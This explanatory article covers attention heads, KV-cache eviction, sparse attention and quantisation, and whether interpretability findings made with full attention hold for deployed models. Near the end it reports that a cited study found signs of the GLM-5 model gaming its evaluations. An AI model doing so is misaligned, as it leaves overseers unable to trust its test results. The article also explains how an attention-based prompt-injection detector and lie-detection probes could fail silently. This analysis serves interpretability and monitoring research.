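# KV-cache compression, sparse attention and whether interpretability findings describe deployed language models

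## Attention, the KV cache and what interpretability studies measure

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Almost all such models are transformers, which process each token's vector of numbers through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer adds something to that vector, and interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. The additions come from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one token's vector at a time, and attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a standard transformer, attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens.

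Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computation produces its outputs. Much of what researchers have learned about language models this way concerns attention heads, and most of it comes from experiments with full attention, in which every token can read every earlier token. Full attention takes a lot of memory and computation on long texts, so companies that serve long-context models have a reason to delete part of what the model has stored about earlier tokens, let it read only a selection, or merge several tokens into one entry. Whether a finding about a head still holds after such a change depends on what the head computes and exactly what the researchers measured.

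### One attention head

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model completed it with "Sally". To produce this completion, at least one attention head must move information from the position of "Sally" to the last position, the second "Aunt".

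The head starts from the vector $x_i$ of the current token and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_Q$, which gives a query $q_i$. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ of each token up to and including the current one by two more learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which gives a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each. These are short vectors, typically of 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, is the score of that position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

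$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head computes the weighted sum of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream of the current token. Abdali, Ko and Cameron (2026), in *AttSVD*, write the weights for all positions at once as $P = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d} + M)$ and the weighted sums as $PV$. The mask $M$ gives every later token a weight of zero. Many models also rotate the queries and keys, but not the values, by an angle that depends on position, so that the distance between tokens affects the score.

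An attention weight depends on all the positions the head can read, not just on the two tokens involved, because softmax divides by a sum over all those positions. Suppose the query scores 4 against "Sally" and 1 against each of two other tokens. Softmax then puts 91% of the weight on "Sally". If the text instead has a thousand other tokens that score 1, the weight on "Sally" drops to 2%, although neither the query nor the key has changed.

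### Keys and values in memory

Because no token attends to later tokens, later text cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens. The model can therefore compute these keys and values once and store them in the KV cache. It doesn't need to store queries, because it uses each query only at that query's own position. Basic caching reduces computation without changing the result, apart from rounding.

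Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, computing the queries, keys and values of many tokens in parallel and filling the cache. The number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length (Tan, Shen et al., 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). A prompt of 32,768 tokens requires about 537 million comparisons per head. In decoding, the model generates tokens one at a time. For each new token, the head compares a single query with every key in the cache, and then the model adds the token's own key and value to the cache. Each token requires little arithmetic, but the hardware has to fetch the entire cache from memory every time.

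Abdali and colleagues give the size of the cache as $2SdLH$ numbers, where $S$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the head dimension, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of key-value heads, and the 2 accounts for keys and values. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. Its cache therefore holds 2 × 128 × 36 × 8 = 73,728 numbers per token, which take up 144 KiB at two bytes per number. A context of 32,768 tokens takes 4.5 GiB, and one of 1,048,576 tokens would take 144 GiB.

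For comparison, eight billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 15 GiB, so at a million tokens the cache for a single conversation would be almost ten times the size of the model. Users share the model's weights, but they can share cache only where their prompts begin identically. Sixteen separate conversations of 32,768 tokens each need 72 GiB of cache in total, and generating one more token for each conversation means moving all 72 GiB through the processor. A provider that shrinks the cache, or reads less of it at each step, can serve more people on the same hardware and serve them faster.

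The calculation uses only eight key-value heads because the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the original transformer, every head had its own queries, keys and values. Sharing them among four query heads reduces the cache to a quarter of its size. Each query head still computes its own weights, so heads in the same group can attend to very different positions. But deleting a cached key removes it for every query head in the group.

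Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves memory by storing one compressed vector for each token and layer, along with a small extra key that carries position. Learned matrices produce the keys and values of all the heads from the compressed vector, so each head in effect has its own keys and values without the model storing them separately.

Neither design hides any token from any query, so both still count as full attention, and the cache still grows with every token. Tan and colleagues make the same point about all methods that share or compress cached entries. Further savings have to come from storing each token in even less memory, keeping fewer tokens, or reading fewer. Abdali and colleagues take the first approach. They approximate each prompt's keys and values with lower-rank matrices and keep every position readable. They report that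 this uses at most about half the memory and performs on par with the uncompressed cache on an agentic benchmark and on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. Eviction methods permanently delete some tokens' entries, while in trained sparse attention the model learns which entries to read.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

The head as described has four matrices, but they do only two jobs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the computation to make this visible. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines the scores and so where the head reads. $W_V$ and $W_O$ matter only through $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes once it has read a token. The output of the head at position $i$ becomes

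$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

with the QK circuit contained entirely in $A$ and the OV circuit in the matrix beside it.

Because of this separation, a single head can't adjust what it copies to suit the position it copies to. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its output depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

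Induction heads, the best-studied heads in language models, illustrate both circuits. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before: after A B … A, it promotes B. In the prompt about the aunt, A is "Aunt" and B is "Sally". One head can't do this from the bare tokens, because the score for "Sally" would have to depend on the word before it, and a score depends only on the vectors at the two positions being compared. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied use two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about "Aunt" into the vector at "Sally". In the second layer, the induction head computes its key for "Sally" from that vector, so the key in effect encodes that the previous token was "Aunt". The query from the second "Aunt" matches this key, so the head attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit raises the probability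 of "Sally" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by behaviour, because nobody could trace the weights of larger models so neatly. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Heads meet this definition to varying degrees, with no sharp cutoff.

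An induction head's attention weights must sum to one even when the current token has not occurred before. Elhage and colleagues observed that the heads in their models then attend to the first token, a special marker at the start of the text. The value vector there is small, so a large weight moves very little information. Such a position is usually called an attention sink. Losing access to a sink can still change the head's output, because the sink's weight shifts to other tokens. If a head places 95% of its weight on the first token and can no longer read that token, softmax scales the remaining 5% up to 100%. The head then writes about twenty times as much of whatever the other tokens contain.

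### What researchers take from attention

The simplest object of study is the attention pattern, the full table of weights $A_{ij}$ for a given text. It is easy to record and draw, and an induction head appears in it as a stripe parallel to the diagonal wherever text repeats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces the dispute over whether such patterns explain anything back to 2019. Elhage and colleagues give reasons for caution. Large weights on a sink mean little, so they prefer to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector. The pattern of a previous-token head also shows only that it reads the previous token, not that an induction head one layer up relies on it completely.

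Researchers can also test a description of an attention pattern by replacing a head's real scores with idealised ones. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this with two-layer models in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. He measured how much of the damage from removing the head this undid. For the previous-token head, a pattern that always reads exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that reads only exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The textbook description of an induction head, even with the attention sink on the first token included, therefore leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, even in a two-layer model.

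Ablation means removing a head and measuring what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues set a head's contribution to the residual stream to zero and compared the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) with and without it. To study in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text goes on, they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of that improvement. For small models with MLPs, they call the evidence that induction heads supply most of it only suggestive. They ran no ablations on their large models because the computation required grows faster than model size. Their evidence for those models is that induction heads appear in the same period of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in which in-context learning jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4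 nats (a unit of loss). This happens in models of many sizes. The coincidence is striking, but something else that changes in that period could cause both. The result is also limited to short texts, since the examples were 512 tokens long.

An ablation study must also choose whether later heads can change their attention patterns. In a full ablation, later heads recompute their patterns from the damaged residual stream. In the pattern-preserving ablation that Olsson and colleagues report, later heads keep their patterns from the intact model, and only what they copy can change. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Fully ablating the previous-token head stops the induction head from finding "Sally", but if later patterns are held fixed, the induction head still reads "Sally" and the previous-token head looks far less important than it is.

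Activation patching replaces part of the computation instead of deleting it. A researcher saves an internal vector while the model processes the prompt about Aunt Sally, then inserts it at the same place in a run on a matching prompt about Aunt Mary. If the model now answers "Sally", that vector carried the information that made the difference. By repeating this for many layers, heads and positions, the researcher can trace how information about the name gets from its first mention to the answer. The method assumes that positions correspond across the two runs and are available to the same heads in both.

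Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of these tools. To build them in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They ran the original model on a prompt, recorded its attention patterns, and held those patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors that normalise each layer's input. They then added correction terms so that the substitute reproduced the original's output exactly on that prompt. With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution becomes an edge in a graph. Pruning the graph cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten but reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

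An exact match on one prompt doesn't prove that the substitute works the way the model does. Without the correction terms, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the model only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturb features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. They report generally good qualitative agreement, with some deviations.

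The fixed patterns are a different kind of limitation. Ameisen and colleagues state that their graphs capture the OV circuits and leave out the QK circuits, so a graph shows what moved between tokens but not why. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph has a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the answer. This means only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which Kamath and colleagues, several of whom also built the original graphs, dismiss as an unhelpful explanation.

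Their remedy relies on a score, before softmax, being a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key, and the pairs that contribute most show why the head attended to that position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that attended to "Sally" favored both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only in its contribution to the scores of those heads, about 3 to 10% of all heads. The model stopped producing "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names instead. So induction in a production model depends at least partly on meaning, whereas the two-layer models matched tokens. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half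 as many heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, which would also make single-head ablations understate what a head does.

Even this method explains attention scores but not attention weights. A weight depends on the scores of all the competing positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify which competitors mattered, so for now a person has to inspect them. Other groups are working on the same gap. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduces ACC++, which extracts the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It uses a single forward pass and needs no patching or substitute model. Barez and colleagues describe the field's scope and standards as still evolving, and one of the open problems they list is whether its methods carry over to architectures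 other than the transformer.

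## What it means for the analysed and the deployed computation to differ

The analysed computation is the forward pass that researchers run themselves and explain in an interpretability study. A forward pass is one run of the model from a text to a prediction. The deployed computation is the runs that produce answers for users, on software that a company has tuned to serve many conversations at once. The two rarely match bit for bit. Many of the differences are harmless, but some can make a finding about an attention head wrong for the deployed model.

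### Four kinds of difference

A deployed system may compute exactly the same function by a faster method. The obvious way to compute attention is to write out the full table of weights and multiply it by the values. At 32,768 tokens that table has about 1.07 billion entries per head, or 2 GiB at two bytes each. FlashAttention, by now a standard method, never writes the table. It works through the keys in blocks, and for each query it keeps only the largest score so far ($m$), a running sum of exponentials ($\ell$) and a running weighted sum of values ($o$). A new block with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$ updates these to

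$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \quad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \quad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block, $o/\ell$ equals the softmax-weighted sum, because the factor $e^{-m}$ appears in both $o$ and $\ell$ and cancels. Every token still attends to every earlier token. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a page in the documentation for the Transformers library, which many researchers use, says that all the library's attention implementations perform the same computation and differ in how much data they move through memory.

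Two other common techniques also leave the function the model computes unchanged. A paged cache stores keys and values in small blocks scattered across memory and records each block's location in a table. Prefix reuse shares cached entries between prompts that begin identically.

Two computations count here as "the same function" if they differ only by rounding. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added measuring points to Qwen3-0.6B while it ran on vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models. Reading most of the internal vectors left the output identical bit for bit. Reading the queries and keys changed it slightly at 16-bit precision and not at all at 32-bit precision. The change occurs because the hardware has to round a number to 16 bits to save it partway through, whereas the optimised program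 would have kept the more precise version. If two candidate next tokens are almost tied, a change this small can alter which one is chosen, and the two texts then diverge even though the model works the same way in both.

In the second kind of difference, the weights stay the same but the function changes. Eviction and query-time selection both cause this when applied to a model trained with full attention. *UNIQUE* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the loss is reversible. Once an eviction method has deleted the entry for "Sally", no later query can read it, whereas query-time selection keeps the entry, so a later query may read it even if the current one skips it. The change may also affect only part of a run. According to *KVzap* (2026), training-free eviction methods usually delete entries after the attention step, which leaves that forward pass unchanged. If such a method deletes entries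 at the end of prefill, the model has processed the prompt with full attention, and the deployed computation differs from the analysed one only after that.

A quantised cache also alters the function, but it keeps every token readable. *HySparse2* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists precision as one of four dimensions along which systems compress the cache, with sharing across heads, sharing across layers and merging along the sequence. The simplest scheme divides each number by a common step size and stores the nearest integer. The largest entry sets the step size, so a single large entry can cause small ones to be rounded to zero. If the largest entry in a key is 12.7, 8-bit integers from −127 to 127 give a step of 0.1, and an entry of 0.5 is stored exactly. With 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7, the step is about 1.8, and the same 0.5 becomes zero.

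Wei and colleagues assume FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, when they compare cache sizes. FP8 would shrink Qwen3-8B's cache for 32,768 tokens from 4.5 GiB to 2.25 GiB. Rounding in its more precise variant changes a number by up to about 6%, against 0.4% for the usual 16-bit format. An error $\varepsilon_j$ in a key shifts that token's score by $q_i \cdot \varepsilon_j/\sqrt{d}$, and softmax then exponentiates the shift. If every entry of a key came out 6% too large, a score of 4 would become about 4.25, and the token's weight relative to the others would rise by 28%. In practice, the errors within a key differ in sign and partly cancel. For most findings about where a head attends, an 8-bit cache can probably be treated as coarse rounding. At 4 bits or fewer, that assumption should be tested before anyone relies on it.

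In the third kind of difference, the weights themselves were trained with another form of attention. The HySparse2 models that Wei and colleagues trained at Xiaomi use full attention in only five of their 49 layers. The sparse layers read the 128 most recent tokens plus the 1,024 earlier tokens that a preceding full-attention layer scored highest, which is 0.4% of the text at a context of 262,144 tokens. A researcher could let every query in these layers read the whole context, but softmax would then divide by a sum over 228 times as many positions as the layers normally handle at that length. That could dilute the weight on the relevant tokens, as it did for "Sally" when a thousand irrelevant tokens were added to the sum. A study that imposed full attention on such a model would therefore describe a computation that the model was not trained to perform and does not perform in deployment.

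Altering a trained model can be hard to distinguish from training a new one. *KVzap* also describes Dynamic Memory Sparsification, which trains an existing model to keep its output distribution while a learned rule removes cache entries. The rule removes them before attention, so prefill is sparse too. Although the method evicts cache entries, it belongs with trained sparse attention because training adapts the weights to the missing entries.

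Finally, the deployed system may run the same function on a different text. An agent framework (software that lets a model use tools to work through a long task) may cut old messages or replace them with a summary when the conversation gets too long. This is easy to confuse with eviction because both discard earlier content, but eviction can leave information about that content in the rest of the cache. Suppose a user types a password in the first message. If the framework cuts that message and the model processes the remaining text afresh, the model receives no information about the password. If an eviction method instead deletes the password's cached entries, later tokens that already attended to them still carry some of that information in their own keys and values.

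If the deployed model received different text from the text analysed, a researcher can record what it received and analyse that instead. A faster method of computing the same function needs no correction. But if the function or the training differs, the analysed and the deployed computation can move information between tokens differently even on identical text.

### Same text, same head outputs, same mechanism

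Two runs of the same model, one with full attention and one with a selector, can agree in weaker or stronger senses. In the weakest sense, they produce the same output text. In a stricter sense, their head outputs match at every position. In the strictest sense, they share the same causal mechanism, meaning that the same interventions have the same effects in both runs.

An attention head can produce the same output through different mechanisms. Suppose a text names Sally twice, the two value vectors are equal, and under full attention a head puts half its weight on each mention. If a selector restricts the head to the second mention, its output stays the same. But replacing the first mention's value vector with the one for "Mary" changes half of what the head writes under full attention and nothing under the selector. A researcher who ran this experiment with the selector would conclude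 that the first mention plays no role.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every pair of tokens a gate that is either open or shut. They then continued training existing models to open as few gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original value. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the share of open gates fell to 0.22% and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, the share fell to 0.44% and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and the model largely kept its benchmark results.

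The models' internal computation changed far more than their scores. On tasks such as copying a string of letters, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. In a toy model that adds two-digit numbers, both versions got the sum right, but the original spread information about each digit over all positions, while the sparse version passed it along a few clear routes.

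Head counts don't fully settle whether the two computations differ, because a smaller circuit might be a surviving part of the old one. The addition model is a clearer case. Its two versions give the same answers but move information in visibly different ways, so patching a given position should have different effects in each. It is only a toy model, but one clear case is enough to show that matching outputs can't prove a matching mechanism.

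Barez and colleagues raise the same point about proxies, such as the substitute models used to build attribution graphs. Two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms, so failing to find a mechanism in the proxy doesn't show that the original lacks it. If a deployed model doesn't use full attention, a full-attention run of it is an unintended proxy of the same kind.

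### The argument

The worry about deployed models can now be put as four premises and a conclusion.

- P1: Deployed long-context models run something other than full attention.
- P2: Interpretability findings come from full attention.
- P3: The difference reaches the quantities that the findings are about.
- P4: Agreement in behaviour does not establish agreement in mechanism.
- Conclusion: The findings may not describe the models that people use.

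P1 is a factual claim about particular systems, and it is true of at least some. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, uses a trained indexer to choose which tokens the model attends to. P3 has to be judged finding by finding. Eviction doesn't change the matrix $W_O W_V$, which is fixed in the weights, so a finding about what a head writes when it attends to "Sally" still holds, but a finding that the head does attend to "Sally" may not. Without P4, a company could answer the worry by showing that its sparse system scores as well on benchmarks as the full-attention version.

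The conclusion is tentative, but it would be hard to notice if it were true, because interpretability tools can fail silently, as Barez and colleagues point out. For example, a steering vector, which is a direction added to the residual stream to change behaviour, raises no error when it stops working.

P2 can be checked directly against what researchers run.

### What studies and tools run

Published interpretability studies usually use short texts. *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, a tutorial for newcomers, uses the smallest GPT-2 model and the prompt "Famous computer scientist Alan". Olsson and colleagues worked with 512 tokens. Draye and colleagues trained on sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer model with a 256-token context as a testbed for interpretability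 methods. Its MLPs are sparse, but its attention is ordinary. Their main worked example is a single sentence about a hungry boy, for which 11 neurons are enough to recover 95% of the probability the model gives to "eat".

Prompt length affects whether the analysed and deployed computations differ. A HySparse2 sparse layer can read 1,152 tokens, so a researcher who runs such a model as designed on a 512-token prompt still gets full attention in the sparse layers. Outsiders can't check what form of attention Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, but almost any selector would keep every token of a dozen-word prompt about Aunt Sally.

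The tools help explain why the prompts stay short. Researchers who study attention patterns need the table of weights that FlashAttention avoids writing. Hugging Face's Transformers library does write the table in its plain version of attention, called eager, which *Attention Interface* describes as a simple matrix multiplication. *Add support for sdpa*, an older change to the library, warns in its documentation that one of the faster implementations switches back to eager when the user asks for attention weights. For a layer with 32 heads, the tables take up 16 MiB at 512 tokens and 64 GiB at 32,768.

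TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, can load more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families. It loads the Hugging Face version of a model, attaches measuring points to it, and by default returns attention patterns as tables with a row and a column for every position. For some architectures, TransformerLens rebuilds the attention calculation itself to expose the scores. Any tool that does this will compute full attention unless someone also rebuilds the selection step. For unusual models, it is safer to use the TransformerLens option that preserves the original Hugging Face attention code. The standard version of nnsight, another popular tool, also runs on the Hugging Face Transformers library.

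Most users are not served by any of this software. vLLM's developers warn that using internal vectors from Transformers in vLLM can cause a whole class of bugs, because of small mismatches between the two. According to *vLLM-Lens*, a post introducing a UK government plugin, researchers often generated text in vLLM and then switched to Transformers to look inside the model. The plugin's developers built it partly for speed. When they recorded one layer's activations in a 30-billion-parameter model, it ran about 8 times faster than Transformers and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. They acknowledge that testing on the cluster they had tuned the plugin for may have favoured it.

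In 2026, several groups built tools that work inside the serving software. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier methods as largely incompatible with realistic inference on models above 10 billion parameters, and introduces a system that records activations during the cached forward pass that produces the text. *OrigaMI* (2026) is a serving engine designed to run interpretability applications during generation. These tools can show what happened in the deployed computation if they expose the quantity being studied.

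Tools for reading a model's internals in vLLM give only limited access to attention. *vLLM-Lens* handles only the residual stream. The tool by Yu and colleagues can read queries, keys, values and head outputs, but not attention scores or weights, because FlashAttention and similar methods never store them. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* notes that the documented use of vLLM's own feature for exporting internal vectors covers only prompt tokens. This excludes decoding, where the effects of eviction after prefill would appear.

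*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin that recovers the missing attention weights by saving the queries and keys during generation and recalculating the weights afterwards. One use is detecting prompt injection, where a malicious instruction is hidden in text that the model reads. The detector measures how much attention certain heads give to the legitimate instruction, and a low value suggests an attack. The example configuration file for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 such heads.

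With full attention, the recalculated weights match the real ones up to rounding. If the engine had used query-time selection, recalculating over all the saved keys would give softmax weights that the model never computed. The choice of heads carries a similar risk because developers pick them in an earlier step that, as Ko and colleagues explain, doesn't require vLLM. The detector thus assumes that heads found in one computation do the same job in another, and if they don't, a security tool could fail without anyone noticing.

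Running a study in a serving engine doesn't make it an exception to P2, either. *VERS* (2026) steers Qwen3-1.7B inside vLLM by editing its residual stream, but the model still uses full attention there. To be an exception, a study must analyse a model that attends selectively. Draye and colleagues' work qualifies because they analysed their sparse models in sparse form, although they designed the sparsity to make the models easier to understand rather than more efficient to run. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2026) studies selective attention directly.

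The exceptions closest to deployment come from *vLLM-Lens*, which ran three lie-detection probes, small classifiers that read the residual stream, on several large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2. In DeepSeek's case, the activations they read included the output of its sparse attention. But the test measured speed on 371 role-playing samples, and the post reports neither the probes' accuracy nor the samples' length. If the samples had fewer tokens than the indexer selects, the sparse attention skipped none of them. The post also cites Read et al. (2026), which found signs that GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion parameters, games its evaluations, and did not find the same in smaller models.

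P2 therefore holds for nearly all of the detailed work on attention heads and circuits. It is weaker for probes and steering, which researchers have begun to run on large models inside their serving engines. A probe can detect that information has reached some position in the text, but not which head carried it there or which tokens that head could attend to.

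## Evicting and skipping cached tokens in models trained with full attention

An engineer can reduce the memory or computation a trained model's KV cache requires, without changing the model's weights, by adding a rule that limits which cached keys and values each head can read. The rule specifies how many entries a head may keep or read (the budget), how those entries are chosen, and during which phase of inference the rule applies. Eviction deletes the entries that aren't chosen, while query-time selection skips them but leaves them in the cache.

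The case for these rules began with *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which tested OPT, an open model family from Meta, on Wikipedia text. In almost all layers, over 95% of the attention weights were below 1% of the largest weight for the same query, which the researchers treated as negligible. They concluded that 5% of the cache would be enough to generate each token.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the count alone, because many small weights can add up to a large total. If one token has a weight of 0.2 and a thousand others have 0.0008 each, the thousand are all negligible by the 1% standard but together hold 80% of the weight. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) calculates that if scores were drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, a head would have to keep about 61% of the tokens to keep 90% of the weight. Trained heads are more concentrated than that,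 but how much more depends on the length of the text. When Yang and Li used measurements at 4,000 tokens to predict the budget needed at 128,000, they were off by a factor of more than 1.5.

### The first tokens and the latest tokens

The simplest rule keeps only the most recent tokens, since the next word usually depends on the last few sentences, but it fails badly. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-13B a 65,000-token book and kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

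The four tokens matter because heads use them as attention sinks. They didn't need to mean anything, since perplexity was 5.60 with line breaks in their place.

StreamingLLM, the method that came out of this experiment, permanently keeps the first four tokens and fills the rest of the cache with the newest ones. It numbers tokens by their position in the cache rather than in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, and the model is processing token 9, the cached tokens get positions 0 to 6 and the new one gets position 7, which makes tokens 3 and 6 adjacent. This keeps all distances within the range used in training, but it changes any attention score that depends on the distance between tokens on opposite sides of the gap.

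Several model families kept a stable perplexity over four million tokens this way, but no head in any layer can read a token once the window has moved past it. Xiao and colleagues state that the method doesn't extend the usable context. It deletes entries from the prompt and the generated text alike as soon as the text outgrows the cache.

### Ranking tokens by the attention they receive

H2O, short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle, spends half its budget on recent tokens and the other half on "heavy hitters", the tokens that have received the most attention so far. It works mainly during decoding. For each new token, every head does the following:

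1. It computes attention weights over the entries in its cache, including the new one.
2. It adds each weight to a running total for the entry concerned.
3. If the cache is over budget, it deletes the entry with the smallest total outside the recent half.

After query $t$, the total attention weight for token $j$ is $s_j = \sum_{i=j}^{t} A_{ij}$, where the weights are computed from the reduced cache once deletions have begun. A deleted entry can't gain more weight, so a wrong deletion is permanent. The totals also favour older tokens, because more queries have attended to them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *G-KV*, note that in long sequences this can evict tokens near the end.

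Zhang and colleagues tested H2O on OPT, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX models with 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. With a fifth of the cache, OPT-30B scored 78.45% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 78.51% with the whole cache and 55.82% when it kept only recent tokens. The smaller cache left room for more conversations at once, so throughput was up to 29 times that of two common serving systems and up to 3 times that of FlexGen, a faster one.

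These scores are weak evidence about long contexts. Each prompt contained five worked examples, but in one comparison, leaving them out lowered a full-cache model's PIQA score by only 1.2 points. When earlier context matters this little, deleting it can't lower the score much. The recent-only cache also had no attention sink, so it probably collapsed for the same reason Llama-2-13B did. Any rule that kept the first few tokens would have looked good by comparison.

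When a chatbot answers questions about a long report, most of the cache comes from the prompt, which H2O was not mainly designed to shrink. *SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compresses the prompt's cache once, at the end of prefill, after the model has processed the whole prompt with full attention. The last 16 to 64 prompt tokens, depending on the setting, form an observation window $W$. In each head, every earlier token is scored by the total attention weight it receives from the window, $s_j = \sum_{i \in W} A_{ij}$. A pooling step then replaces each token's score with the highest score within a few positions of it. For each head, SnapKV keeps the cache entries for the top-scoring tokens and the window, and deletes the rest of the prompt's entries. It deletes nothing during generation, so the cache grows by one entry per generated token.

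The method uses pooling because answers are often longer than one token. Li and colleagues warn that without it, a model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and invent the other digits. The first token of a passage tends to attract the most attention, and the model then copies the rest one token at a time, partly with induction heads. This works only if the neighbouring entries are still in the cache.

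The method assumes that the end of the prompt is enough to predict which positions the model will need. Li and colleagues checked this on conversations with prompts of over 3,000 tokens. The positions that were important for the last 128 tokens of the prompt were largely the ones the model used in each of the four 128-token stretches of the answer that they examined.

They then tested four models on 16 tasks from LongBench, where prompts averaged about 13,000 tokens. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Mistral-7B scored 40.94 with SnapKV keeping 1,024 entries per head, against 42.77 with the whole cache. H2O scored 36.54 with four times as many entries. Li and colleagues' description of SnapKV's losses as negligible is fair for most of the tasks, but not for summaries of government reports, where keeping 1,024 entries cut every model's score by 19 to 29%. This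 may be because a good summary draws on the whole document.

With SnapKV and 1,024 cache entries, a 7-billion-parameter model also found one sentence hidden in a long document, reliably up to 140,000 tokens and with slightly lower accuracy up to 380,000. Without compression, the model ran out of memory at 33,000 tokens, so there is no full-attention result to compare with beyond that length.

Li and colleagues also found that different positions were important for different questions about the same document. They use this to argue against rules that ignore the question. It is also a problem for SnapKV in a conversation with several turns, because the first question determines which parts of the document remain in the cache when the second one arrives.

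### One head, two different caches

The table below shows invented attention weights for an induction head on the text "Aunt Sally smiled, so I hugged Aunt", which the model should continue with "Sally". Each row shows where one query's attention goes, except the last two, which give the scores that H2O and SnapKV would compute from these weights without pooling.

| Query | Aunt | Sally | smiled | , | so | I | hugged | Aunt |
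|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 1.00 | | | | | | | |
| Sally | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | | | |
| smiled | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | | | | | |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | | | | |
| so | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | | | |
| I | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| hugged | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Aunt | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
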